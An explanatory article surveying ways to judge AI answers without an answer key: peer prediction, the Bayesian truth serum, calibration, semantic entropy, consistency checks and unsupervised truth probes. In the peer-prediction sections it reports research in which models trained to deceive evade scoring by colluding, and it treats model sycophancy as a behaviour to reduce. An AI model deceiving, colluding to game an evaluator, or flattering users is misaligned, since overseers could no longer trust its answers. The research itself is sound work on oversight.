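Methods based on agreement estimate the accuracy of judges' existing verdicts, while peer prediction is meant to improve the reports people give. It rewards each respondent according to how her report relates to other people's reports, so that she does best by being honest even though nobody ever reveals the right answer. Economists designed it for people, and researchers now also use it to evaluate and train language models.

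### Why paying for agreement fails

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) develops peer prediction for cases such as product reviews, where there may be no objective measure of quality to check a review against. The simplest rule would pay a reviewer whenever her report matches another reviewer's. In an example from the paper, half of all products are good and half are bad. A customer has an 85% chance of a good experience with a good product and a 45% chance with a bad one.

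Suppose two customers try the same product, and the first has a bad experience. This makes the product more likely to be bad, but the second customer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. The first customer would therefore earn more on average by claiming that hers was good. If both customers reason this way, they give every product a good review.

Judges of AI answers would have the opposite problem. Suppose two judges, each with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, assess answers of which 1% are correct. When an answer looks correct to one judge, the other still has an 83% chance of failing it, so judges paid to agree would earn the most by failing every answer.

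Miller and colleagues instead use each customer's report to forecast the other's. If the first customer reports a bad experience, the system forecasts a 54% chance that the second will report a good one. If she reports a good experience, the forecast is 71%. Her score is the logarithm of the probability forecast for the second customer's report. The table shows her expected score if the second customer is honest. Scores closer to zero are better.

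| Her actual experience | If she reports "good" | If she reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Bad | −0.75 | −0.69 |

Honest answers now score higher in both rows. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium, which means nobody can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

However, the system needs the share of good products to make its forecasts. For AI answers, that share is the base rate of correct answers, which is unknown. If testers assumed a base rate of 50% while the two judges knew it was 1%, a judge who thought an answer looked correct would expect a score of −1.46 for passing it and −0.45 for failing it. She would therefore expect a higher payment for misreporting what she found.

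### The Bayesian truth serum

Radanovic and Faltings (2017), in *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge*, note that no payment rule for a single question can guarantee an honest equilibrium unless its designer knows the respondents' beliefs or asks for additional information. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, asks for additional information. Each respondent gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the respondents will give each possible answer. If she chooses answer $k$, her score is

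$$\underbrace{\log\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}}_{\text{information score}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\sum_j \bar x_j \log\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}}_{\text{prediction score}}$$

Here $\bar x_k$ is the share of respondents who chose $k$, and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of all respondents' predictions of that share. The information score is positive if her answer is more common than people predicted. In the second term, $y_j$ is her prediction for answer $j$. This term is zero if her predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the predictions count.

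For example, suppose 65% of respondents answer yes, but everyone predicted that 75% would. The information score is log(0.65/0.75), or −0.14, for a yes and log(0.35/0.25), or +0.34, for a no. If $\alpha$ is 1, everyone also loses 0.02 for the inaccurate prediction.

Honest answers score well because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the answer is no will expect more noes than someone who believes it is yes. She will therefore expect the group's average prediction to underestimate the noes, so she will think "no" is the answer most likely to be surprisingly common. This reasoning doesn't need a known base rate, but it assumes that respondents share a prior and update it by Bayes' theorem. The designer needn't know what that prior is. The reasoning also requires enough respondents that no one person can change the averages much.

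### The surprisingly popular answer

Asking people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer can help find the correct answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) recommends choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. If 65% answer yes but the average prediction was 75%, the method selects no.

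When Prelec and colleagues asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes, probably because it is a large and famous city. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, and those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg expected to be in the minority, so "yes" was less popular than predicted. When the researchers asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is, the majority was right and "yes" was more popular than predicted.

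Weighting votes by confidence can't reliably identify the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical questions that have different correct answers but draw the same votes, with the same confidence, from ideal Bayesian respondents.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence in their answer | 83% | 83% |
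| Share of yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Surprisingly popular answer, which is correct | No | Yes |

Only the predictions distinguish the two cases. Respondents know roughly how many people would vote yes if yes were correct and how many would if no were correct, and their predictions fall between the two. The actual yes vote matches one of these figures, so it is higher than predicted if yes is correct and lower if no is correct.

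In experiments with 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions for which respondents also stated their confidence, it made 36% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22% fewer than a rule that picks the answer with the highest average confidence, though this last difference could be due to chance.

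The gains varied a lot by subject, with errors falling by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. Predictions near 50% rarely overturn a majority, and the average predicted vote share was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the general knowledge questions, compared with 22% of the questions in the other studies. The method can correct a shared bias, as it did with art prices. Professionals knew that most artworks are cheap, so an average professional had only a 30% chance of recognizing that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, and the majority did so only 10% of the time. Using the predictions reduced the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

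A knowledgeable minority can therefore win if it has real evidence and the respondents can predict how others will vote. Suppose a correct proof would convince 95% of judges and a persuasive wrong one would convince 70%. If the judges know this, their average prediction will fall between those figures. A 70% pass rate will then be lower than predicted, and the method will correctly mark the proof as wrong without anyone knowing the base rate of correct proofs. But if the judges think a wrong proof would convince only 40%, they might predict a pass rate of 60%. The actual 70% would then make "correct" surprisingly popular, and the method would accept the wrong proof.

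The method also can't make up for evidence that none of the respondents have. Prelec and colleagues claim only that it selects the best answer given what respondents know, and for an open question the respondents' evidence may be incomplete or misleading.

### Markets that settle without an outcome

An ordinary prediction market pays traders once an event has happened. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market for questions whose answers may never become known. Traders report probabilities one after another, and after each report the market ends with some fixed probability. All but a few traders receive a payment that depends on the final forecast. If a trader reported $p$ and the final forecast is $f$, her score is

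$$f\log p + (1-f)\log(1-p)$$

This score is highest when $p$ equals $f$, so she should report the final forecast she expects on average. If later traders know everything she knows and more, and all use Bayes' theorem, this average is her own probability. For example, if she thinks a statement has a 40% chance of being true, she might expect further evidence to raise the forecast to 70% or lower it to 20%. The two forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average 40%, or she should already have changed her forecast. She should therefore report the same probability whether she is scored against the final forecast or against the truth.

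The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes this design as a sequential form of peer prediction and not really a market. It is more critical of otherwise ordinary markets that settle on their own final price, which it compares to a bubble with no fundamental value. One market predicted 75% of the results of scientific replications correctly, and its organizers settled it on the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The survey rejects this as evidence for such markets because the traders had believed the market would settle on the replication results.

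Srinivasan and colleagues' design has a stronger justification, but it still relies on later traders having better information. If every trader repeats an opening forecast of 50%, no trader can gain by reporting anything else. On an open conjecture, later traders may have read more opinions but be no closer to a proof.

### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to written answers. Several AI models answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading another's. The answer that the expert has read receives the score

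$$\log P(\text{other answer}\mid\text{this answer}) - \log P(\text{other answer})$$

If reading one answer doubles the probability the expert assigns to the other, the score is log 2, or 0.69. Each model's final score is the average over all pairings.

In theory, informative answers score well because someone who understands a question can often predict other people's mistakes. In their conference slides, Qiu and colleagues ask how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The obvious answer is 3, but the correct one is 4. Someone who knows why it is 4 can guess that many people will say 3, but people who say 3 are unlikely to predict that others will say 4.

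Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects in their training experiment. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs and an expert with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters. Similar training barely changed models that had not been made deceptive.

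Qiu and colleagues claim that a weak expert can be an advantage. They compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model, using experts of different sizes. When the copies had 5 to 20 times as many parameters as an AI judge, the judge's ratings were worse than random guessing at identifying the honest copy. Peer prediction still worked when the copies were more than 100 times the size of the expert. They suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answers on its own, so it relies more on the answer it reads, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

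But the advantage was inconsistent. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen expert and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, the honest copy scored higher on only 44% of the questions, worse than chance. The best result, 81%, came from an expert several times larger than the models it assessed.

The scores were also much worse at identifying correct answers than the results on deception might suggest. This table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, where 0 means no relationship.

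| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues call the low correlations a statistical artifact, because a continuous score can't correlate perfectly with a yes-or-no outcome. This explains only a small part of the shortfall, since a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of correct and wrong answers would still have a correlation of about 0.80. It also can't explain the negative correlations, which mean that wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones. Peer prediction did better than judges of the same size when both were very small, but the largest judge had the best result.

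Even a good peer prediction score would only rank the answers, so the highest-scoring answer to an open question could still be the most informative of several wrong ones.

### Collusion and differing beliefs

The original method has equilibria in which nobody reports anything useful. In the product example, the two customers each score −0.63 on average if they report honestly. If both always report a good experience, they each get a higher score of −0.34, and neither can improve it by changing her report alone.

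Later designs try to remove this advantage. Under Qiu and colleagues' rule, models that always give the same answer score zero, because the expert learns nothing new about the next copy from reading one. But the expert must already have learned what the models do. Otherwise, it would probably find one copy a good predictor of the others and reward the repetition. Respondents who all reverse their answers can also score as well as honest ones, because a reversed answer carries just as much information.

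Qiu and colleagues proved only that a respondent can't gain by deceiving alone, and they acknowledge that collusion remains a problem. They tested groups of four models with a 7-billion-parameter expert. A lone deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three models were deceptive, the deceptive ones scored better. With a much smaller expert, the honest models still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. AI models could produce the same effect without coordinating, because they share many errors.

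The standard theory also assumes that all respondents start with the same prior. Qiu and colleagues relax this by using many respondents and experts with varied beliefs, drawn from the same population. Their proof requires the number of each to be at least

$$16K\,\log\left(K+\frac{N}{\delta}\right), \quad\text{where } K=\frac{I+L}{\epsilon}$$

In this formula, $I$ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, $L$ limits how far priors can differ, $N$ is the number of possible answers, $\epsilon$ is the most that anyone could gain by lying, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a question with four options, setting $I+L$ to 1, $\epsilon$ to 0.1 and $\delta$ to 5% gives about 720 respondents and 720 experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, the same values give nearly 800,000 of each. Smaller groups may work, but the theorem doesn't cover experiments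 with a handful of models and one expert.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) avoids differing priors by using many responses from one model to the same prompt. Each response includes an answer and a prediction of how the other responses will be split, and its Bayesian truth serum score is the training reward. The goal was to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. On true-or-false questions, the share of answers that the model changed under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The training did not use known correct answers, but it needed much more computing power than methods that do.

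### Honest answers that are wrong

Mytsyk and colleagues' model became more accurate because it already tended to give the right answer when it wasn't pressed to give a different one. They note that their score depends on what the model believes, not on what is true. If a model believes a false conjecture, rewarding honesty will only make it affirm the conjecture more consistently.

Asking more models may not solve this problem. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that polling AI answers did not consistently improve accuracy on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, apparently a later version of the same work, explains that models often agree because they make the same mistakes. Mytsyk and colleagues treat this as a reason to reward surprisingly common answers instead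 of common ones. That can help when some responses are better informed than the majority, but not when all of them are wrong in the same way.

*Agents-as-Peers* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a simpler method, in which 12 AI agents grade one another. The agents' average grades correlated at 0.90 with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 0.54 for the grades they gave themselves. The correlation on school mathematics problems was 0.87. But these figures compare whole agents, not individual answers, and the agents may have known the benchmarks from training. According to the paper, these results also don't validate the grades on open-ended tasks.

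*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) raises a different problem with peer comparison, which is that it can underestimate how informative an answer is. Suppose two respondents each report a coin toss correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. One report carries 0.53 bits of information about the toss but only 0.32 bits about the other report, because either report can be wrong.

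Robertson's alternative compares a model's answers only with each other. The tester asks a question twice. If the two answers differ, the model scores −1. If they match, the tester keeps asking randomly chosen questions until one produces the same answer, and the score is the number of questions this took, minus 1. A model that answers carelessly scores poorly, because it either changes its answer when the question is repeated or gives the same answer to too many different questions.

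But this measures how much an answer reveals about which question the tester asked, not whether the answer is correct. On 100 questions with different correct answers, a model that was always right would score 99 on average, and so would a model that gave a different wrong answer to each question and repeated it every time.

### Models not trained on the score

Payments can change people's behavior if they understand the rules and want the money. A language model that has neither been trained on a score nor learned that testers are using one has no such incentive. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that, on their theory alone, the method should work only for models trained on the score. The theory could also apply to a model that works out, while answering, how to maximize its score, but the proof that honesty is an equilibrium gives no reason to trust other models.

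For those models, the score only measures how well one answer predicts another. It may still be useful, but testers have to measure its accuracy on stand-in questions, as they would for any other checker. In Qiu and colleagues' results, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Someone who assumed that the mathematics correlation also held for general knowledge would tend to choose the less accurate answers.

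The theory becomes more relevant when a model is trained on the score, but it may not explain the results. Mytsyk and colleagues compared four scoring rules, all of which have an honest equilibrium. Only the Bayesian truth serum and a simpler rule called Peer Truth Serum reduced sycophancy, and both reward rarer answers more. They suspect that this extra reward causes the improvement, but call this a conjecture because they tested only four rules on one dataset. If they are right, a proof that a rule rewards honesty is not enough to predict whether training on it will make a model more truthful.

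## What a system's own confidence and consistency reveal

Without an answer key, testers with only one AI system can ask how confident it is in an answer, ask the same question again, or ask related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Its average stated confidence would also give the missing base rate if the system were calibrated, meaning that its answers are right as often as its stated confidence implies. If a calibrated system gives 1,000 answers with an average confidence of 12%, about 120 are correct.

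### Calibration and the base rate

To measure calibration, testers group graded answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. In its more common version, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, and a system that always states 50% scores 0.25.

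A calibrated system can still be useless for choosing between answers. If 12% of its answers are correct and it reports 12% confidence in every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures how well confidence does this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no information and 1 means perfect ranking.

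Calibration depends on the base rate of correct answers, but AUROC doesn't. Suppose a system reaches its answer without backtracking on 80% of the questions it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. On an exam where it gets half the questions right, it is calibrated if it reports 80% confidence when it didn't backtrack and 20% when it did. Testers then give it open questions, and it answers only 5% of them correctly. If its backtracking rates and reported confidence stay the same, only about 17% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence will be correct.

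| | Stated confidence | Correct on the exam | Correct on the open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backtracking | 80% | 80% | 17% |
| Backtracking | 20% | 20% | 1.3% |

The AUROC is 0.80 on both sets, but on the open questions the average stated confidence is 34%, almost seven times the true success rate. Testers could correct each stated confidence by multiplying its odds by the prior odds for the open questions and dividing by the prior odds for the other set. But this requires the base rate on the open questions, which they hoped to learn from the stated confidence.

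### Stated confidence on hard questions

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* found a similar pattern on real conjectures. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, with a probability for each. Of these, 87 remained after exclusions.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated probability | Solved |
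|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved 9. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had said 50% every time. Someone who knew only that the success rate was about 10%, and gave that probability for every problem, would have scored about 0.09.

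The ranking was better, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70, so it would have made sense for a mathematician with limited time to start with the first group. This evidence is weak, because one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. The model often gave a high rating to a problem that it could reduce to a simpler one, and then couldn't solve the simpler one.

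Letting the model choose the problems doesn't explain its overconfidence. A calibrated model would have solved about half of the problems it rated at 50%, even if it had picked them by that rating. But the design leaves out every problem the model rated below 50%, so it can't show whether the model recognizes problems it has no chance of solving.

Overconfidence also appears on questions with known answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported an average confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all of its answers had a confidence of 90% or more, so keeping only those would have removed almost none. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the plain version of the test and mildly overconfident on a version with buried evidence.

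Models can also be underconfident. On questions that *ConfidenceBench* (2026) classes as unknowable, the better models tended to report 25% confidence, the level that stood for "I don't know", but they guessed right far more often than that. Testers who learned from the conjectures to lower a model's stated confidence would therefore make that confidence less accurate on these questions. Newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the same generation, had 0.367, the worst in the study.

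Some measured overconfidence comes from errors in the answer key. If a system is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, but 10% of the key is wrong, its measured accuracy will be about 81%. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They could confirm only 668 as originally written, corrected another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, so the original would have made their confidence look less justified than it was.

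### Semantic entropy

Instead of asking for a confidence, testers can ask the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. The difficulty is that two answers can have different wording and the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this in three steps:

1. Ask the question ten times, with the model's usual randomness switched on.
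2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model decides whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so, they go in the same group.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are.

In the simpler version of the method, $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, and

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The main version weights each answer by the probability that the model assigned to its words, but the two performed similarly.

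If ten answers split 6, 3 and 1 among three meanings, the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings have an entropy of 2.30 nats. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of zero, whether they are right or wrong.

If the three meanings exclude one another, at most one is correct, so at least four of the ten answers must be wrong. The split doesn't show whether the other six are right. But some groups are compatible. In one case, the method put answers that gave a full date and answers that gave only the year in separate groups, and so reported uncertainty where there was none.

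Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change for no good reason. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. A classifier they trained on graded answers also averaged 0.69, and did worse when the new questions came from a different set than the training questions. Semantic entropy has an advantage on open questions because it has no training set that new questions could differ from.

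Answers to a yes-or-no conjecture can have only two meanings. If a system writes ten different flawed proofs that a conjecture is true, their conclusions all agree and the entropy is zero. For long texts, Farquhar and colleagues split each answer into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of the answers to those questions. They tested this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. Testers could try the same with the steps of a proof.

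### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model makes every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well several methods separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors, using four models and two sets of trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 more samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer.

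| Method | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability the model gives its own answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal activity | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

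The low figures for semantic entropy follow almost automatically from the definition. Self-consistent errors have an entropy near zero, while some correct answers vary, so the errors tend to look more certain than the correct answers. The more important finding is that errors that vary became much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of the remaining errors, and low entropy ruled out a smaller share of them. The models are now old, and Tan and colleagues did not establish why self-consistent errors persist.

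A second model helped because it often didn't repeat the error. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. This is compatible with the high overlap that Kim and colleagues found, because they counted only multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. Llama-3.1-70B is also much larger and may have correctly answered many of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got wrong. The two classifiers in the table still need an answer key, because they are trained on graded answers.

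### Checking related answers against each other

In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed checking AI systems for contradictions when the systems may be better at a task than the people testing them. Few people can say whether a strong chess program has rated a position correctly. But if it gives different ratings to two equivalent positions, at least one rating is wrong. Forecasts can be tested the same way, and those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated even simple rules, such as that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%.

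Suppose a system gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6. These should sum to 1 but sum to 1.3, so the two forecasts are off by at least 0.3 in total, and at least one is off by 0.15 or more. The numbers don't show which. Only the second forecast is wrong if the right probability for the claim is 0.7, only the first is wrong if it is 0.4, and both are wrong if it is 0.05.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure the size of a contradiction by how much money someone could make from it. They treat the forecasts as prices in a betting market and calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happens. For a claim with probability $p$ and its negation with probability $q$, this profit is

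$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

If a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6, a trader could make a guaranteed profit of about $0.095 for each dollar that the market's operator puts up. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of $0.01 or more as a violation, which is roughly what forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 would yield. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs.

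They then compared consistency with accuracy on 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 that an AI model had written from news articles, all of which had resolved. The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score for some of the ten checks. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Rule | Forecasting sites | News articles |
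|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for the same question reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) fits with P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check may have done best because it is hard to pass without knowledge. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks, but fails the conditional one because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

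These correlations compare whole forecasters, so they don't show that a consistent forecast on a particular question is more likely to be right. Part of the relationship is also due to better models tending to be better at everything. Scores on a general knowledge exam correlated with forecasting accuracy too, at 0.55 and 0.38. Paleka and colleagues tested a limited set of models, all from 2024 or earlier, and left out forecasters that did worse than always saying 50%.

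Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini's contradictory forecasts with the consistent ones that the trader would choose. In the example above, this changes 0.7 and 0.6 to about 0.555 and 0.445. The new forecasts contradicted each other less on the checks used to adjust them, but not reliably on other checks. Consistency predicted accuracy among unadjusted forecasters, but it may stop doing so once developers train for consistency. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which can already reveal contradictions but can't yet confirm any forecast.

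### Contrast-consistent search

Other methods look for a pattern in a model that behaves like truth, without using any labels. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the best-known one, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in 2022. It writes each claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and records the model's internal activity for each version. It subtracts the average for all the "yes" versions or all the "no" versions, so that the word itself doesn't explain the difference. It then trains a probe, a simple formula that turns this activity into a probability, to minimize

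$$\left(p_{\text{yes}} - (1 - p_{\text{no}})\right)^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}}, p_{\text{no}})^2$$

The first term penalizes contradictions, and the second penalizes uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 have a total penalty of 0.45. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 don't contradict each other but have a penalty of 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.1 have a penalty of only 0.01.

Swapping the two probabilities, from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, doesn't change the CCS score, so the score doesn't show which end of the scale means "true". In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and others pointed out that many features besides truth satisfy the same constraints. For example, if a prompt mentions a character's opinion, "the character agrees with this" is also true of exactly one of the two versions. They showed that CCS could pick up that feature instead of correctness.

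### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to solve this problem by adding a second requirement. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of true and false labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. Each set of labels gets the score

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labels}) - \text{number of contradictions}$$

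where $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label, and $\alpha$, usually 50 at the start, sets how much predictability counts. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the current labels. The claim can be one that already has a label.
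3. If this contradicts an existing label, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$, keep it with a probability that depends on the size of the drop and decreases over time.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The search sometimes accepts a worse score, which helps it escape from a bad start. With the published settings, it has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers $U$ by 5 at the first step and about a 1% chance after 2,500 steps.

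Wen and colleagues used the resulting labels to train Llama 3.1 models to judge answers, and compared them with models trained on other labels.

| Task | ICM labels | Answer key | Human annotators | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% |
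| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% |

CCS reached only 67% on the first task and 63% on the second. On the third, the "correct" answer was the majority view of four people, so the result shows closer agreement with a human consensus than training on single annotators produced. Wen and colleagues also tested a task that people do badly, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time, and a model using ICM labels was right about 80% of the time, nearly the same as when it used the answer key.

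ICM failed when the model had no information about the testers' criterion. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. They also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched a version trained on human labels, but it scored lower on mathematics and code.

For the first two tasks, the only logical rule was that two different answers to a question can't both be true, and calling every answer false doesn't break it. Such uniform labels were rare on the misconceptions test, but the risk could be greater for open questions, where nearly all the answers may be wrong.

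### What a coherent set of labels represents

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes that ICM succeeds because answers to which a pretrained model assigns high joint probability tend to follow patterns in the vast amount of text it was trained on. Choosing the most coherent answers is like choosing the simplest explanation, where the pretrained model determines what counts as simple. The paper therefore calls the whole process semi-supervised, even though the last stage uses no labels. If this is right, ICM should work best where the text already contains good evidence about the answer. An open question may have little such evidence, and people's shared mistakes about it may be easy to predict from one another.

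Coherent labels can also reflect opinions instead of facts. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions. Its labels gave 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for the real survey answers. Equally accurate but less coherent labels gave worse results. Results varied by country, with large gains for Turkey and Jordan and a loss for Brazil. The method predicted opinions well, but people in those countries disagree with one another, so several incompatible sets of labels can each be coherent.

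In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how often label-free methods find the wrong feature. They used CCS, similar probes and a less compute-intensive substitute for ICM, which repeatedly relabels examples using the model's previous labels. When they added a character who agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the tense of a solution made little difference. When they used a prompt about whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than factual accuracy.

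Canavan and colleagues also varied the base rate in the training examples. CCS worked about as well or better when every mathematics solution was wrong, but much worse when every one was right. The first result is encouraging for open questions, where most answers may be wrong, but it surprised the researchers and may not hold elsewhere. In a second experiment, the methods tried to detect malicious computer commands after training on sets in which 99% or 100% of the commands were safe. None of the methods that learned from those sets had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on easy labeled questions reached 0.87 with the larger of two models but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

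The methods were also overconfident when no right answer existed. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments. The political judgments should have scored near the middle of the scale, but their scores were about as extreme as those for the mathematics, even with methods that separated right from wrong solutions well. A confident label on an open question could therefore mean that the model has found the answer, or only that the question resembles a topic on which people hold strong views. Combining several probes, or adding easy labeled questions to the training, helped only in some cases.

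### Inconsistency as proof of error

A set of correct answers can't contain a contradiction, so it always passes a valid logical check, which means the check has a sensitivity of 100% for correct sets. If a set fails, at least one answer in it is wrong, whatever the base rate. But a check may be invalid if two forecasting questions look like opposites and resolve under slightly different rules, because both forecasts could then be right.

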